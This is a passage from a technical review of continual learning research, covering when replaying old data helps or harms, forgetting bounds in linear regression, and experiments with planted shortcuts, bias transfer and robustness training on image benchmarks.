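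A learner that keeps its weights but drops the old data starts at 3 and trains only on the new task. Its total error is about 1.33, which is lower than replay's total for any task longer than one step. Replay's advantage over the reset learner therefore came entirely from its starting point. Instability comes from continuing to optimise for old tasks, not from inheriting old parameters. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that keeping the weights changes only the transient error, not the instability term. Old data can still speed up learning in a real network, for instance by supplying more examples of a shared pattern, but a model with one weight cannot represent this.

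These totals count only errors on the new task. At the end, the replay learner has an error of 0.25 on each task, while the other two have almost no error on the new task and an error of about 1 on the old one. Replay therefore has the lower average error across both tasks, 0.25 against about 0.5. This makes average lifelong error the wrong measure when old abilities matter in themselves, such as when the first hospital is still using the model. Lanzillotta and colleagues limit their claims to real-time performance for this reason.

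### How the tasks drift

Lanzillotta and colleagues calculate instability for tasks whose loss is a quadratic function of the weights. In this setting, instability has two parts: the gap between the compromise solution for all tasks and the current task's optimum, and the extra noise from mixing tasks within a batch. This noise rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. The main analysis assumes that learning rates are small and constant, and that loss surfaces curve along the same directions in every task. An appendix removes the assumption about curvature.

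Over many tasks, the balance depends on the environment's "growth rate", which is how quickly the expected squared distance between the k-th task's optimum and the origin increases with k. This squared distance stays limited in bounded environments, grows in proportion to k in random walks, and grows in proportion to k² when the optimum drifts steadily in one direction.

The random walk shows why faster drift need not favour either learner. Suppose a single optimum starts at 0 and moves by a random amount with variance s² before each task. By task k, the optimum's expected squared distance from 0 is ks², which sets the reset learner's initial error. Its expected squared distance from the average of all k optima, where the replay learner settles, is about ks²/3. Both distances are proportional to ks², so s² cancels from the break-even point. If each update removes 1% of the remaining distance,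 that point approaches 3/(1 − 0.99²), or about 150 steps. In Lanzillotta and colleagues' general formula for the random walk, the amount of drift also does not affect the critical duration, while a lower learning rate lengthens it. The lack of dependence on drift partly reflects the choice of baseline, because a learner that always restarts from the same point has a larger initial error as the tasks move away from it.

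Between the two extremes is their Window algorithm, which keeps its weights and trains on the W most recent tasks, including the current one. With W = 1 it trains only on the current task, like the learner that started at 3 in the example. As W grows it approaches joint-task learning. For large numbers of tasks, the best window depends on the drift:

| Movement of the optimum | Growth of its squared distance from the origin | Best window |
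|---|---|---|
| Stays within a fixed region | None | All past tasks |
| Random walk | Proportional to k | A limited number of recent tasks |
| Steady drift in one direction | Proportional to k² | The current task only |

The table shows how errors scale, but the critical task duration still applies. Even in a fixed region, old data can do more harm than good if tasks have different optima and last long enough.

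Task length also affects the best window. In simulated random walks, the best window was 173 tasks when each task lasted one step, 17 at ten steps, 2 at 100 steps and 1 at 1,000 steps. With these settings, the Window algorithm matched or outperformed both joint-task and independent-task learning. However, Lanzillotta and colleagues calculated the window from the known statistics of the drift, which a deployed system would have to estimate.

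Instability also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained deep linear networks, which can represent only linear functions. They compared a scaling that leaves the internal features almost unchanged during training with one that lets the network learn new features. The networks could represent the same functions under both scalings, but instability was several orders of magnitude higher when the features barely changed.

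### Tests on images and robots

Lanzillotta and colleagues then tested the two learners on three benchmarks. CLEAR contains photographs of ten classes that change gradually between 2004 and 2014. MD5 combines five unrelated image datasets, and MT10 consists of ten simulated robot tasks, such as closing a drawer. The table gives accuracy, or success rate for MT10, averaged over all of training rather than measured at the end.

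| Benchmark | Length of each task | Independent-task learning | Joint-task learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | 3,000 steps | 46.5% | 68.1% |
| MD5 | 3,000 steps | 47.0% | 43.0% |
| MT10 | 500 epochs | 51.4% | 27.4% |

Old data helped when the tasks changed gradually and hurt when they were unrelated. On CLEAR, the joint learner's lead shrank from 21.6 to 9.1 points as task length rose from 3,000 to 12,000 steps, because the reset learner had more time to catch up. Estimated instability at the longest task length was indistinguishable from zero, so the theory predicts that the lead will shrink towards zero without reversing. On MD5 and MT10, the joint learner was already behind at the shortest task length tested, so none of the three benchmarks showed the predicted crossover from benefit to harm.

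To separate the effects of changing inputs from those of changing labels, researchers used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and either shuffled the pixels in a central patch of each image or reassigned some of the labels. Instability stayed near or below zero when they shuffled pixels, even when the patch covered the whole image. Instability rose to 1.4, 4.7 and 13.7 points of accuracy when they reassigned 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels. This fits the earlier distinction between changes that leave one function correct everywhere and changes that require different answers for the same input.

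The robot result needs more careful interpretation. The joint learner did worse even though it received a label identifying each task and five times as much simulated experience per epoch. However, it had to spread the same number of updates as the other learner over every task introduced so far. In separate tests on pairs of tasks, training together often helped one task and harmed the other. Closing a drawer improved with almost every partner task, while pushing an object got worse with most of them.

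Lanzillotta and colleagues also did not benchmark the learner that keeps its weights but trains only on the current task, leaving this to future work. It is therefore unclear how much of the 21.6-point lead on CLEAR came from replayed photographs and how much from inherited weights.

### Forgetting in linear regression

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, calculate how well a linear model still performs on earlier tasks when it is trained on one task after another with no protection against forgetting. The average lifelong error does not measure this. The paper's motivating example is a pedestrian detector trained in one country at a time.

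The analysis assumes that many weight vectors fit each task's data perfectly and that at least one vector, w*, fits every task. The inputs may differ between tasks, but the relation between input and label stays the same. Retention and robustness should be most compatible in this case. Training on a task to zero error moves the weights to the nearest vector that fits it. Each move brings the weights closer to w* or keeps them at the same distance, but they may stop fitting earlier tasks.

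For two tasks, forgetting depends on the angle θ between the sets of weights that fit them. With suitably scaled data and a single angle, the largest possible forgetting after k rounds of training, alternating between the tasks, is

½ (cos²θ)^(k−1) sin²θ.

After one round on each task, forgetting is 0.125 at 45° but only 0.015 at 10° or 80°. At a small angle, fitting the second task barely moves the weights away from the first task's solutions. Near a right angle, the nearest solution to the second task almost fits the first as well. After ten rounds, forgetting is below one millionth at 45° but still 0.008 at 10°. Very similar tasks cause little forgetting at first, but repetition removes it slowly because each round changes the weights only slightly.

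Forgetting can be much worse over long sequences of tasks. Evron and colleagues construct sequences in which the model forgets almost everything, and its loss on past tasks comes close to the largest value their assumptions allow. Consecutive tasks in these sequences are similar, so each update makes little progress towards w*, but the last task is almost at right angles to most of the others. Gradual change between neighbouring tasks therefore doesn't guarantee retention, even when a single model could fit them all.

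Repeating the tasks in a cycle or sampling them at random prevents this, and later work has improved the guarantees for random order. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, proved that a random order prevents catastrophic forgetting in long enough sequences even if no task is repeated. Their bound shrinks at least as fast as 1/T^(1/4) for T tasks, whatever the number of weights. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) shows that no algorithm can guarantee a rate faster than 1/k after k randomly ordered tasks. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) proves that plain sequential training achieves this rate, with expected forgetting of at most

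10 R² ‖w*‖² / k,

where R limits the scale of the data. If R and the length of w* are both 1, expected forgetting after 1,000 tasks is at most 0.01. These guarantees offer less help when the world itself determines the order. An engineer who can shuffle the tasks usually has all their data, and could use joint training instead.

### Similarity, order and the number of weights

The results above assume that one weight vector fits every task. In *Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning*, Lin, Ju and colleagues (2023) give each task its own true weight vector but draw all inputs from the same Gaussian distribution. They derive exact formulas for expected forgetting and for generalisation error. They define generalisation error as the final model's average error on noise-free test data from the tasks it trained on, so it measures what this report calls in-distribution performance.

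With n examples per task, p > n weights and no noise, expected forgetting after two tasks is

F = (r² − r)‖w₁‖² + (1 − r)‖w₂ − w₁‖², where r = 1 − n/p.

The vectors w₁ and w₂ are the tasks' true weights. The matching formula for average final error is

G = (r²/2)(‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖²) + ((1 − r²)/2)‖w₂ − w₁‖².

The following values come from these formulas when both true weight vectors have length 1. A model with all its weights at zero would have an average error of 1.

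| Relation between the tasks | Forgetting, p = 2n | Final error, p = 2n | Forgetting, p = 10n | Final error, p = 10n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| Unrelated (at right angles) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| Opposite | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.31 | 1.19 |

Negative forgetting means that learning the second task improved performance on the first. In this table, more similar tasks lead to less forgetting, whereas Evron and colleagues found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity after one round. Lin and colleagues vary the correct answers while Evron and colleagues vary the inputs, so the two results use different notions of similarity.

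The table also shows that a model can forget little and still have high error. For unrelated tasks, increasing the number of weights from 2n to 10n cuts forgetting from 0.75 to 0.11 but leaves the final error at 1.00. For identical tasks, the same increase raises the final error from 0.25 to 0.81. As the number of weights grows without limit, forgetting approaches zero and the final error approaches that of an untrained model, because a fixed number of examples determines a shrinking share of the weights and the model has little to forget.

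This effect depends on how the data are generated. *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model* (2025) studies two tasks whose inputs come from hidden variables. With enough extra weights, the model performs well on the first task before and after it learns the second. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025) points out that this analysis does not account for task similarity.

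With more than two tasks, their order also matters. Lin and colleagues find that forgetting tends to be lowest when dissimilar tasks are next to each other early in the sequence. With two kinds of task in equal numbers, alternating between them minimises forgetting for sequences of four or six tasks. With four tasks, making the first two less alike can reduce forgetting, though by their formula this happens only when p is below about 2.6n. Small experiments with neural networks on handwritten digits showed similar effects of order and similarity. The order that minimises forgetting does not always minimise final error. For example, if one task differs from all the rest, the best position for it can depend on which of the two is being minimised.

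Task order can affect forgetting even with replay. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) proves that a model that replays all the old data can still forget an early task when the accumulated noise from later tasks outweighs the early task's signal. Training on tasks with stronger signals first can prevent this. *Theoretical Insights into Overparameterized Models in Multi-Task and Replay-Based Continual Learning* (2024) gives exact results for replay in linear models and reports similar behaviour in deep networks.

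Guarantees for neural networks are more recent. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) splits forgetting on test data into a rise in training loss on earlier tasks and a gap between training and test performance that develops as the model learns later tasks. It identifies conditions under which ordinary gradient descent makes both arbitrarily small.

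### A game between new and old tasks

*Formalizing the Generalization-Forgetting Trade-Off in Continual Learning* (Krishnan and Balaprakash, 2021) models the trade-off as a two-player game. The first player alters a batch of old and new examples to raise the model's loss as much as possible, which simulates a large difference between the current task and the next. The second player then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. Both players use gradient steps.

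Krishnan and Balaprakash prove that every task has at least one local balance point, where neither player can do better through a small change, and that this sequence of moves approaches it. The proof assumes a bounded, differentiable cost, bounded gradients that do not vanish, and a learning rate that falls to zero. The balance point changes with each task, and its existence does not guarantee high accuracy on either the old tasks or the new one. They also show that no method can guarantee equal performance on an unlimited number of tasks, so a learner has to give some tasks more weight than others.

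In their paper, "generalisation" means adapting successfully to a new task, not performing well on an unseen distribution. On a domain-incremental version of Split CIFAR-100, their method reached 62.1% average accuracy on the tasks in the sequence, compared with 51.8% when they disabled the game's first player. Altering the inputs resembles some forms of worst-case robust training, but these tests did not measure accuracy under conditions absent from training.

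### What the results imply for unseen distributions

None of these results guarantees performance in an environment the model has not trained on. The linear-regression results on forgetting concern past tasks. Average lifelong error is measured on each next observation, which usually comes from a task the model is already training on. Only the first error after a change of task measures performance before the model adapts, and that error contributes little to the average when the task is long.

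The closest result is in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, which also bounds the expected error on a new task. But that task comes from the same random source as the earlier ones, and the result bounds the average error, not the worst case over environments that the source may never produce. Rosenfeld and colleagues' results on invariant risk minimization (IRM) address unseen environments but assume access to all the training environments at once.

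Suppose that, in the example with a single weight, training stops and the model is tested in a third environment without adapting to it. The replay learner's weight is 3.5 and that of the learner trained only on the new task is 4, so replay has the lower error if the third optimum is below 3.75. If new optima can lie anywhere between 3 and 4, replay also has the lower worst-case error, 0.25 against 1. If the optimum instead moves on to 5, replay's error is 2.25 and the other learner's is 1. In this example, retaining the old task lowers the worst-case error when new optima fall between the old ones, but raises the error when they keep moving in the same direction.

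## Experiments with planted shortcuts and altered images

Researchers can test whether continual learning makes a model rely on a shortcut by adding one to the training images and leaving it out of the test images. They then know which feature is spurious, which tasks contain it and how often it appears, whereas with real data they usually have to guess. Most of this work dates from 2022 and 2023 and uses small image networks, so the direction of an effect is more reliable than its size.

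### Shortcuts that change with every task

Lesort built a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-10, all with the same two classes. One class contains vehicles and horses, and the other contains the remaining animals. Each training image has a 2×2-pixel coloured square at a random position. Each class has its own colour, and both colours change with every task. The test images have no squares.

When every training image had a square, a network trained on one task was almost perfect on test images with squares but close to chance (50%) on images without them. Over the full sequence of tasks, networks sometimes reached a good solution and soon lost it. Lesort therefore averaged the test accuracies measured after each task instead of reporting only the final score.

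The experiment included continual versions of IRM and group DRO. Both methods need data from several environments at once, so Lesort stored 100 images per class and replayed images from earlier tasks alongside the current ones. Two other robust methods, IB-ERM and spectral decoupling, used replay in the same way. IB-ERM adds a penalty to ERM that discourages the network from keeping more information about the input than it needs. Spectral decoupling encourages the network to keep learning features after it has found one that fits the training data.

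When every image contained a square, group DRO, IB-ERM and spectral decoupling did better than plain replay, but IRM did poorly. All the methods averaged below 70%, compared with 96.73% for a network trained on images without squares.

Even when the colours change between tasks, a network can still classify by colour if it learns all twenty colours and the class that each one indicates. This rule makes no errors on the training images unless two tasks assign similar colours to opposite classes. It also satisfies IRM's condition, because a classifier that makes no errors is optimal in every environment. This may partly explain why IRM failed here but succeeded on Colored MNIST, where colour sometimes indicated the wrong class during training.

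When 75% or fewer of the training images had squares, the ranking changed, and plain replay and fine-tuning with no protection against forgetting gave the best results. At 75%, a network that used only the squares and guessed on the other images would be right 87.5% of the time, so it could still lower its training loss by learning to recognise the objects. Fine-tuning also had little to forget, since every task contained the same kinds of object. Limiting each task to some of the original ten classes made little difference to the results.

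Poor tuning probably does not explain the robust methods' weak results at 75%. Lesort chose settings for each of these methods using about 100 runs on five environments, all available at once, with squares in 75% of the images. The settings for replay and fine-tuning came from a less intensive search on a single task. However, the robust methods might have done better at 100% with settings chosen for that case.

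Pretraining the network on CIFAR-100 largely removed the problem, probably because the pretrained features ignored the squares. Dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on a few of them, did not help. Because pretraining fixes the problem so easily, Lesort advises against using this dataset to benchmark robust methods.

Pretraining did not solve the separate problem of local spurious features, which predict the label within one task but not across the sequence. To isolate this problem, Lesort divided each of four image datasets into five tasks with different classes. He trained a separate linear classifier for each task on fixed features from a pretrained network, then froze it. Accuracy was much lower when the prediction could be any class from the five tasks than when each image's task was given.

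Choosing among more classes is harder in any case, so the experiment included a control that assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features. This control lost much less accuracy. Another control ruled out differences in the scale of the classifiers' outputs as the cause. Since nothing could overwrite the old weights, the remaining loss came from the features each classifier had selected.

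### How shortcuts pass between tasks

A shortcut from one task can affect predictions on another task whose data are balanced. Lee and colleagues call this bias transfer and studied it in all three continual learning settings.

| Dataset | Setting | What the model predicts | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Task-incremental | Type of object | Whether the image is in colour or greyscale |
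| CelebA | Domain-incremental | Whether a face is young or old | Gender |
| Split ImageNet-100 | Class-incremental | Type of object | A watermark common in photographs of cartons |

The first two datasets have a shortcut of adjustable strength. In the strongest version of Split CIFAR-100S, half of the classes have 99% greyscale training images and the other half have 99% colour images. In the neutral version, every class has equal numbers of both.

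To measure reliance on a shortcut, Lee and colleagues take the images that a model classifies correctly, change only the shortcut, and count how many predictions become wrong:

BMR = (correct predictions that become wrong after the change) / (all correct predictions).

BMR stands for bias-flipped misclassification rate. If a model classifies 800 images correctly and gets 200 of them wrong after colour images become greyscale and greyscale images become colour, its BMR is 25%. Some of these errors may occur because greyscale images are harder to recognise, so a model's BMR is best compared with that of a model trained on neutral data.

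Changing only the gender of a face in a photograph is difficult, so for CelebA they compared accuracy on women and men instead. Suppose a model recognises 90% of young women and 70% of young men as young, and 60% of old women and 80% of old men as old. The gap between women and men is 20 points in each class, so the average gap, which they call the difference of classwise accuracy (DCA), is also 20 points.

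In experiments with two tasks, Lee and colleagues varied the strength of the shortcut in one task and measured its effect on the other, which had neutral data. They also adjusted each continual learning method's settings to favour stability or plasticity. They measured the balance in each version as forgetting minus intransigence, so a higher value meant more plasticity.

When the first task contained a shortcut, models relied on it more in the second task, and this effect was larger when the settings favoured stability. This fits the argument that EWC's penalties can preserve a model's reliance on a shortcut. The effect also appeared with plain fine-tuning on Split CIFAR-100S and Split ImageNet-100, but fine-tuning removed the effect on CelebA.

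The pattern reversed when the shortcut was in the second task. On Split CIFAR-100S and CelebA, it increased reliance on the shortcut in the first task most under plain fine-tuning and least when the old weights stayed frozen. Split ImageNet-100 showed almost no difference, possibly because class-incremental models tend to assign old images to new classes whether or not the images have a watermark.

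These effects also appeared in longer sequences. On Split CIFAR-100S, a colour shortcut in the first of ten tasks still increased reliance on colour in the last task, although the nine later tasks had neutral data. Accuracy on the last task was about the same with and without the early shortcut, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In sequences of five tasks trained with LwF, reliance on colour in the final task grew with the number of earlier tasks that contained the shortcut. On CelebA, models trained on one task with a gender shortcut and another with a smiling shortcut relied more on both in a third, neutral task.

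In Gu and Shi's later experiment with a magenta patch, the models trained on clean images first. As with replay, covering the patch raised accuracy on the affected classes, from 60.6% to 69.1% with EWC and from 60.0% to 69.5% with plain fine-tuning. Because the two methods gave such similar results, the gains probably came from the earlier training on clean images rather than from EWC's protection against forgetting. This agrees with the finding that pretraining reduced reliance on coloured squares.

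However, the patch was a weaker shortcut than the squares. It marked both affected groups of classes, so it separated them from the other new groups but not from each other. Gu and Shi also used only one type of network and four runs, and they warn that the result may change with a different dataset or a less conspicuous patch.

### Damage that appears after later tasks

A shortcut may do little harm at first but make a model forget more as it continues to learn. Guo, Chen and Yu (2023), in *Out-of-distribution forgetting*, trained networks on handwritten digits one class at a time, from 0 to 9. In one version, they added a faint four-pixel square to the corner of 90% of the training images of the digit 3. The training images of other digits and all the test images had no square.

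The main example uses orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which limits forgetting by restricting the directions in which the weights can change. The table gives accuracy on the digit 3.

| Training images of the digit 3 | Just after learning 3 | After learning all ten digits |
|---|---|---|
| No squares | 99.54% | 89.33% |
| Squares in 90% | 92.85% | 51.90% |

The squares lowered accuracy by less than 7 points at first and by more than 37 by the end. Forgetting on images without squares rose from about 10 to 41 points, although accuracy on the other digits hardly changed. The same squares had almost no effect when a network trained on all ten digits together.

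Guo and colleagues suggest that the network learns to identify a 3 by the square, so the continual learning method protects the wrong features. Learning later digits can then disrupt the features the network needs to recognize a 3 without the square. In a related test, they replaced the square with adversarial changes, small alterations calculated to mislead a network. Accuracy on unaltered images of 3 fell from 88.62% to 50.64% when the network learned 5, and from 37.91% to 24.80% when it learned 8. In a comparison using a separate small network, 5 and 8 also resembled an unaltered 3 more than other digits did.

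Joint training may avoid the damage because the network must distinguish the 10% of 3s without squares, about 600 images, from every other digit throughout training. It learns the digit's shape from these images, much as group DRO benefits from the rare images of waterbirds on land. A continual learner sees these 3s before most of the other digits and can later replay only the few it has stored.

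Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with the second of ten classes. The table gives final accuracy on that class, in per cent.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | No squares in training | Squares in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWM | Restricts weight changes | 52.6 | 33.8 |
| AOP | Restricts weight changes | 60.1 | 27.7 |
| iCaRL | Replay and preserved outputs | 68.9 | 55.1 |
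| Experience replay | Replay | 54.8 | 46.8 |
| DER++ | Replay and preserved outputs | 85.2 | 80.8 |
| GDumb | Retrains from scratch on stored images | 74.4 | 66.0 |
| CN-DPM | Separate parameters | 44.8 | 45.9 |

Results for the two groups of methods are not directly comparable because the experiments on methods with stored images put a one-pixel mark in 50% of the affected images, while those on the other methods put a 2×2 square in 90%. Results also varied by several points between runs, so the smaller losses are less certain. Separate parameters prevented the extra loss, but CN-DPM, which uses them, had the lowest accuracy of the seven methods when there were no squares.

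GDumb's result suggests that overwritten weights are not the only cause. GDumb trains a new network on a small, balanced set of stored images, so later training cannot overwrite an earlier solution. The squares still appeared to reduce its accuracy, perhaps because few of the stored images lacked them, but the drop was only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

The position of the affected class in the sequence also mattered. When a model trained with iCaRL learned 100 CIFAR-100 classes one at a time, squares in the second class reduced its final accuracy from 47.4% to 28.0%. Squares in the 50th or 90th class reduced final accuracy by only about 3 points, which is within the variation between runs. This would be expected if most of the damage happens while the model learns later classes.

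Guo and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to first train the network to assign images of random noise to an eleventh class. This raised final accuracy on the digit 3 from 51.90% to 85.17% when its training images had squares, but lowered it from 89.33% to 86.31% when there were no squares. They tested the remedy only with OWM on handwritten digits and describe it as preliminary.

### What replay leaves out

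Replay can restore ID accuracy without restoring accuracy on new combinations of familiar features. In *Studying Generalization on Memory-Based Methods in Continual Learning*, del Rio, Hurtado and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise the font of a single character. Their dataset had 10,000 synthetic images of ten characters in ten fonts. They held out one font per character from training, so ten of the 100 combinations appeared only in the OOD test.

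In the training data, each character never appears in one of the fonts. A network that recognises fonts independently of characters should handle these missing combinations. But a network can improve its ID predictions by using the character to rule out the missing font, and this shortcut makes it wrong on the OOD test.

del Rio and colleagues divided the characters into two, four, five or ten tasks and used replay with 50 to 1,000 stored images. Larger buffers raised ID accuracy until it matched that of a network trained on all the characters together. Accuracy on the missing combinations stayed below the level of joint training, and the gap between ID and OOD accuracy grew with the size of the buffer.

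The experiment shows that replay can recover the ID accuracy of joint training without recovering its OOD accuracy. The abstract states that replay can strongly impair OOD generalisation, but the experiment does not show that OOD accuracy was worse with replay than it would have been without it. A growing gap between ID and OOD accuracy is not enough to establish this, because both scores can improve while the gap grows. If ID accuracy rose from 50% to 90% and OOD accuracy rose from 40% to 60%, for example, the gap would grow from 10 to 30 points.

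To find where the problem arose, del Rio and colleagues froze the network and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the network's internal features. A probe trained on all 100 combinations recognised fonts well on both tests, so the features contained the necessary information. A probe trained without the missing combinations still had a large gap between ID and OOD accuracy, whatever the size of the replay buffer. The researchers concluded that the network's final classifier was mainly responsible.

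The successful probe's training data included combinations that were missing from the original classifier's training data. Its success shows that suitable features exist, but not that a classifier could learn to use them correctly from the original data. A later study of robot policies, *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, also examines whether replay preserves OOD performance.

### Retraining the final layer

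If a model's features are adequate but its final classification layer relies on a shortcut, retraining only that layer may reduce this reliance. Lee and colleagues tested this with a method called group-class balanced greedy sampling (BGS). During continual learning, BGS stores equal numbers of images for every combination of class and shortcut, such as colour and greyscale images of each object. After the last task, it retrains only the final layer on these images.

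The shortcut no longer predicts the class in the stored images. The table gives average accuracy and BMR, as percentages, for ten tasks from Split CIFAR-100S with shortcuts of random strength. BGS stored 2,000 images, and experience replay used the same number before and after BGS was added.

| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | BMR | BMR with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 19.5 | 47.4 | 52.0 | 30.4 |
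| EWC | 35.6 | 49.3 | 46.7 | 28.5 |
| LwF | 59.6 | 66.9 | 28.0 | 16.8 |
| Experience replay | 60.8 | 65.0 | 25.5 | 17.6 |

BGS improved both measures for every method. Fine-tuning, EWC and LwF do not normally store old images, so some of their gain in accuracy probably came simply from storing them. With experience replay, which gives the fairest comparison, BGS raised accuracy by about 4 points and lowered BMR by about 8.

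The results on CelebA showed more of a trade-off. With 640 stored images, adding BGS to experience replay reduced the average accuracy gap between groups from 37.5 to 30.5 points, while average accuracy fell from 81.0% to 80.0%. With EWC, the gap fell from 36.3 to 32.7 points, but the results varied by about 10 points between runs, so this reduction is less convincing.

Adding group DRO to EWC on CelebA reduced the gap further, from 36.3 to 21.8 points, but also reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.3%. On Split CIFAR-100S, adding group DRO to LwF lowered BMR from 28.0% to 23.4% with almost no change in accuracy, a smaller improvement than BGS gave. Lee and colleagues chose group DRO's settings using only the first three of the ten tasks, which may have limited the benefit.

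Both BGS and group DRO need labels that identify the shortcut in each training image. The watermarked photographs in Split ImageNet-100 had no such labels, so Lee and colleagues could not test BGS on them. They also note that the network's features may remain biased after BGS retrains the final layer.

Retraining the final layer can help only if the earlier layers have learned the true feature as well as the shortcut, and recent work suggests that this requirement can be a serious limit. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* proves that a shortcut can suppress the true feature, and describes the assumption that the earlier layers learn both as demanding and without theoretical support.

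*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on data with and without shortcuts and finds that all parts of the network contribute to shortcut learning. Early layers mostly encode the shortcut, while later ones mostly lose information about the true feature. The balance varies between datasets and types of network, so the result with fonts is not a general justification for retraining only the last layer.

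### When training for robustness reduces forgetting

Robustness and retention improved together when researchers trained networks to recognise altered images. In *The Role of Robust Generalization in Continual Learning*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained networks to use both texture and shape, because image networks often rely on texture, which becomes less reliable when images are blurred or drawn in another style.

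For each new image, the method makes a copy with the same content but the texture of another image, for example a car with the surface pattern of a cat's fur. The network learns to give the original and the copy the same correct label. A further loss brings its predictions on the two images closer together:

L = KL(p‖q) + KL(p̃‖q).

Here p is the prediction for the original image, p̃ is the prediction for the copy, and q is the prediction from averaging the network's outputs for both. KL measures the difference between two probability distributions. The network's own predictions serve as training targets, and the method adds no parameters. When replay is available, the method takes textures from stored images but replays those images unchanged, because replaying altered copies gave slightly worse results.

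Shi and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. The network learned 50 classes first and then ten more in each of five steps, with 20 stored images per class. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on the first 50 classes. After the last step, they tested the network on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and on drawings and other renditions of the same objects.

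With replay and distillation, which preserves the old network's outputs as LwF does, the new method reduced forgetting from 9.20 to 6.92 points. Average ID accuracy across the sequence rose from 76.55% to 78.76%, and accuracy on renditions rose from 26.66% to 39.53%. Corruption error, a standardised error rate that can exceed 100, fell from 87.16 to 67.59. Forward transfer, which compares accuracy on each task with that of a network trained from scratch, rose from 1.08 to 3.16.

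The method also improved three published continual learning methods:

| Method | Forgetting (points) | Average ID accuracy | Corruption error | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCIL | 12.88 | 77.03% | 86.02 | 25.80% |
| CCIL with shape and texture training | 7.80 | 79.16% | 69.74 | 40.12% |
| PODNet | 6.05 | 77.95% | 113.19 | 20.72% |
| PODNet with shape and texture training | 4.72 | 78.45% | 100.64 | 27.19% |
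| AFC | 3.51 | 78.68% | 110.53 | 18.44% |
| AFC with shape and texture training | 1.35 | 80.83% | 93.83 | 28.75% |

Adding the new training improved all four measures in every case. But methods that forgot less were not always more robust. Without the new training, AFC forgot much less than CCIL and had slightly higher ID accuracy, yet did considerably worse on corrupted images and renditions. Each method used its own published code, so other differences in training may partly explain this.

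Shi and colleagues attribute the reduced forgetting to flatter minima, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. Later training must move the weights further to cause much forgetting. When they moved the trained weights in random directions, the loss on the first task rose more slowly with their method than without it. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because training on later tasks does not change the weights at random.

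Other ways of improving robustness did involve a trade-off. Training on images with noise, blur and distorted colours reduced forgetting and improved OOD performance but lowered ID accuracy, as did training on images restyled as paintings. Some of the reduction in forgetting may be because a network that starts with lower accuracy has less accuracy to lose.

The benefit of shape and texture training persisted with up to 50 steps after the first task. It was smaller for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, where forgetting fell from 6.56 to 5.12 points and corruption error from 82.36 to 76.75. Shi and colleagues suggest that transformers may already learn better representations of shape and texture.

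*Unveiling the Tapestry* (Shi, Jing and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of this work, argues that continual learning methods in turn improve OOD generalisation. The earlier results fit this claim, since replay and distillation together reduced corruption error from 116.43 to 87.16 even without shape and texture training. But the OOD test covered all the classes in the sequence, and a network that has forgotten a class will also fail on corrupted images of it. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better retention rather than greater robustness on the classes the network remembers.

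*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) uses adversarial changes to train a continual learner and reports less forgetting and better transfer. In most of its tests, robustness to adversarial changes improved while ordinary performance stayed competitive or rose. This robustness does not guarantee good performance under natural changes, such as a new camera or hospital.

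*Sequentially Acquiring Concept Knowledge to Guide Continual Learning* (2026) tests SACK, a method that uses concepts to select examples, by adding it to iCaRL. On CIFAR-100 images with altered contrast, frost or compression, SACK often kept accuracy 3 to 5% higher at mild and moderate severity, but it made almost no difference at the highest severity.

All these image changes leave the correct label unchanged, and robustness and retention are most compatible under this kind of shift. The results therefore do not contradict the experiments with planted shortcuts.

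### Causes and real-world frequency

Planting a shortcut lets researchers establish cause and effect. In the experiment with the digit 3, for example, the two versions used the same method and sequence of tasks, and only one had squares in the training images. Researchers can then repeat the runs to estimate how much of the difference is due to chance. With data from two hospitals, the scanners, patients and diagnostic practices may all differ, which makes the effect of any one feature much harder to isolate.

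But the researchers also choose how common and how strong the shortcut is. Guo and colleagues found that the squares had little effect on the digit 3 until they appeared in a large share of its training images. Lesort considers a shortcut in every image unrealistic, but robust methods did better than plain replay only in that case. These experiments therefore cannot show how often continual learning preserves harmful shortcuts in practice.

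The shortcuts in CelebA and ImageNet are closer to real conditions because they come from existing datasets. Young women and old men are over-represented in CelebA, and networks trained on ImageNet may mistake a watermarked object for a carton. However, Lee and colleagues adjusted the balance of CelebA and divided both datasets into artificial sequences. To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would need data in their natural order and tests for shortcuts that nobody planted.

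## What fine-tuning does to the robustness of pretrained image models

Large pretrained image models can often recognise objects in drawings, photographs from unusual viewpoints and other images unlike ordinary test photographs. Fine-tuning on new data can reduce this ability. Robustness is then one of the earlier abilities the model needs to retain, so a method that limits forgetting may help preserve both robustness and performance on earlier tasks.

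Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-1K, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and from variants that keep its classes but change the images. ImageNet-V2 contains new images collected using the original procedure. ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and sculptures, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white drawings, and ObjectNet varies the pose, background and viewpoint. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard network misclassified.

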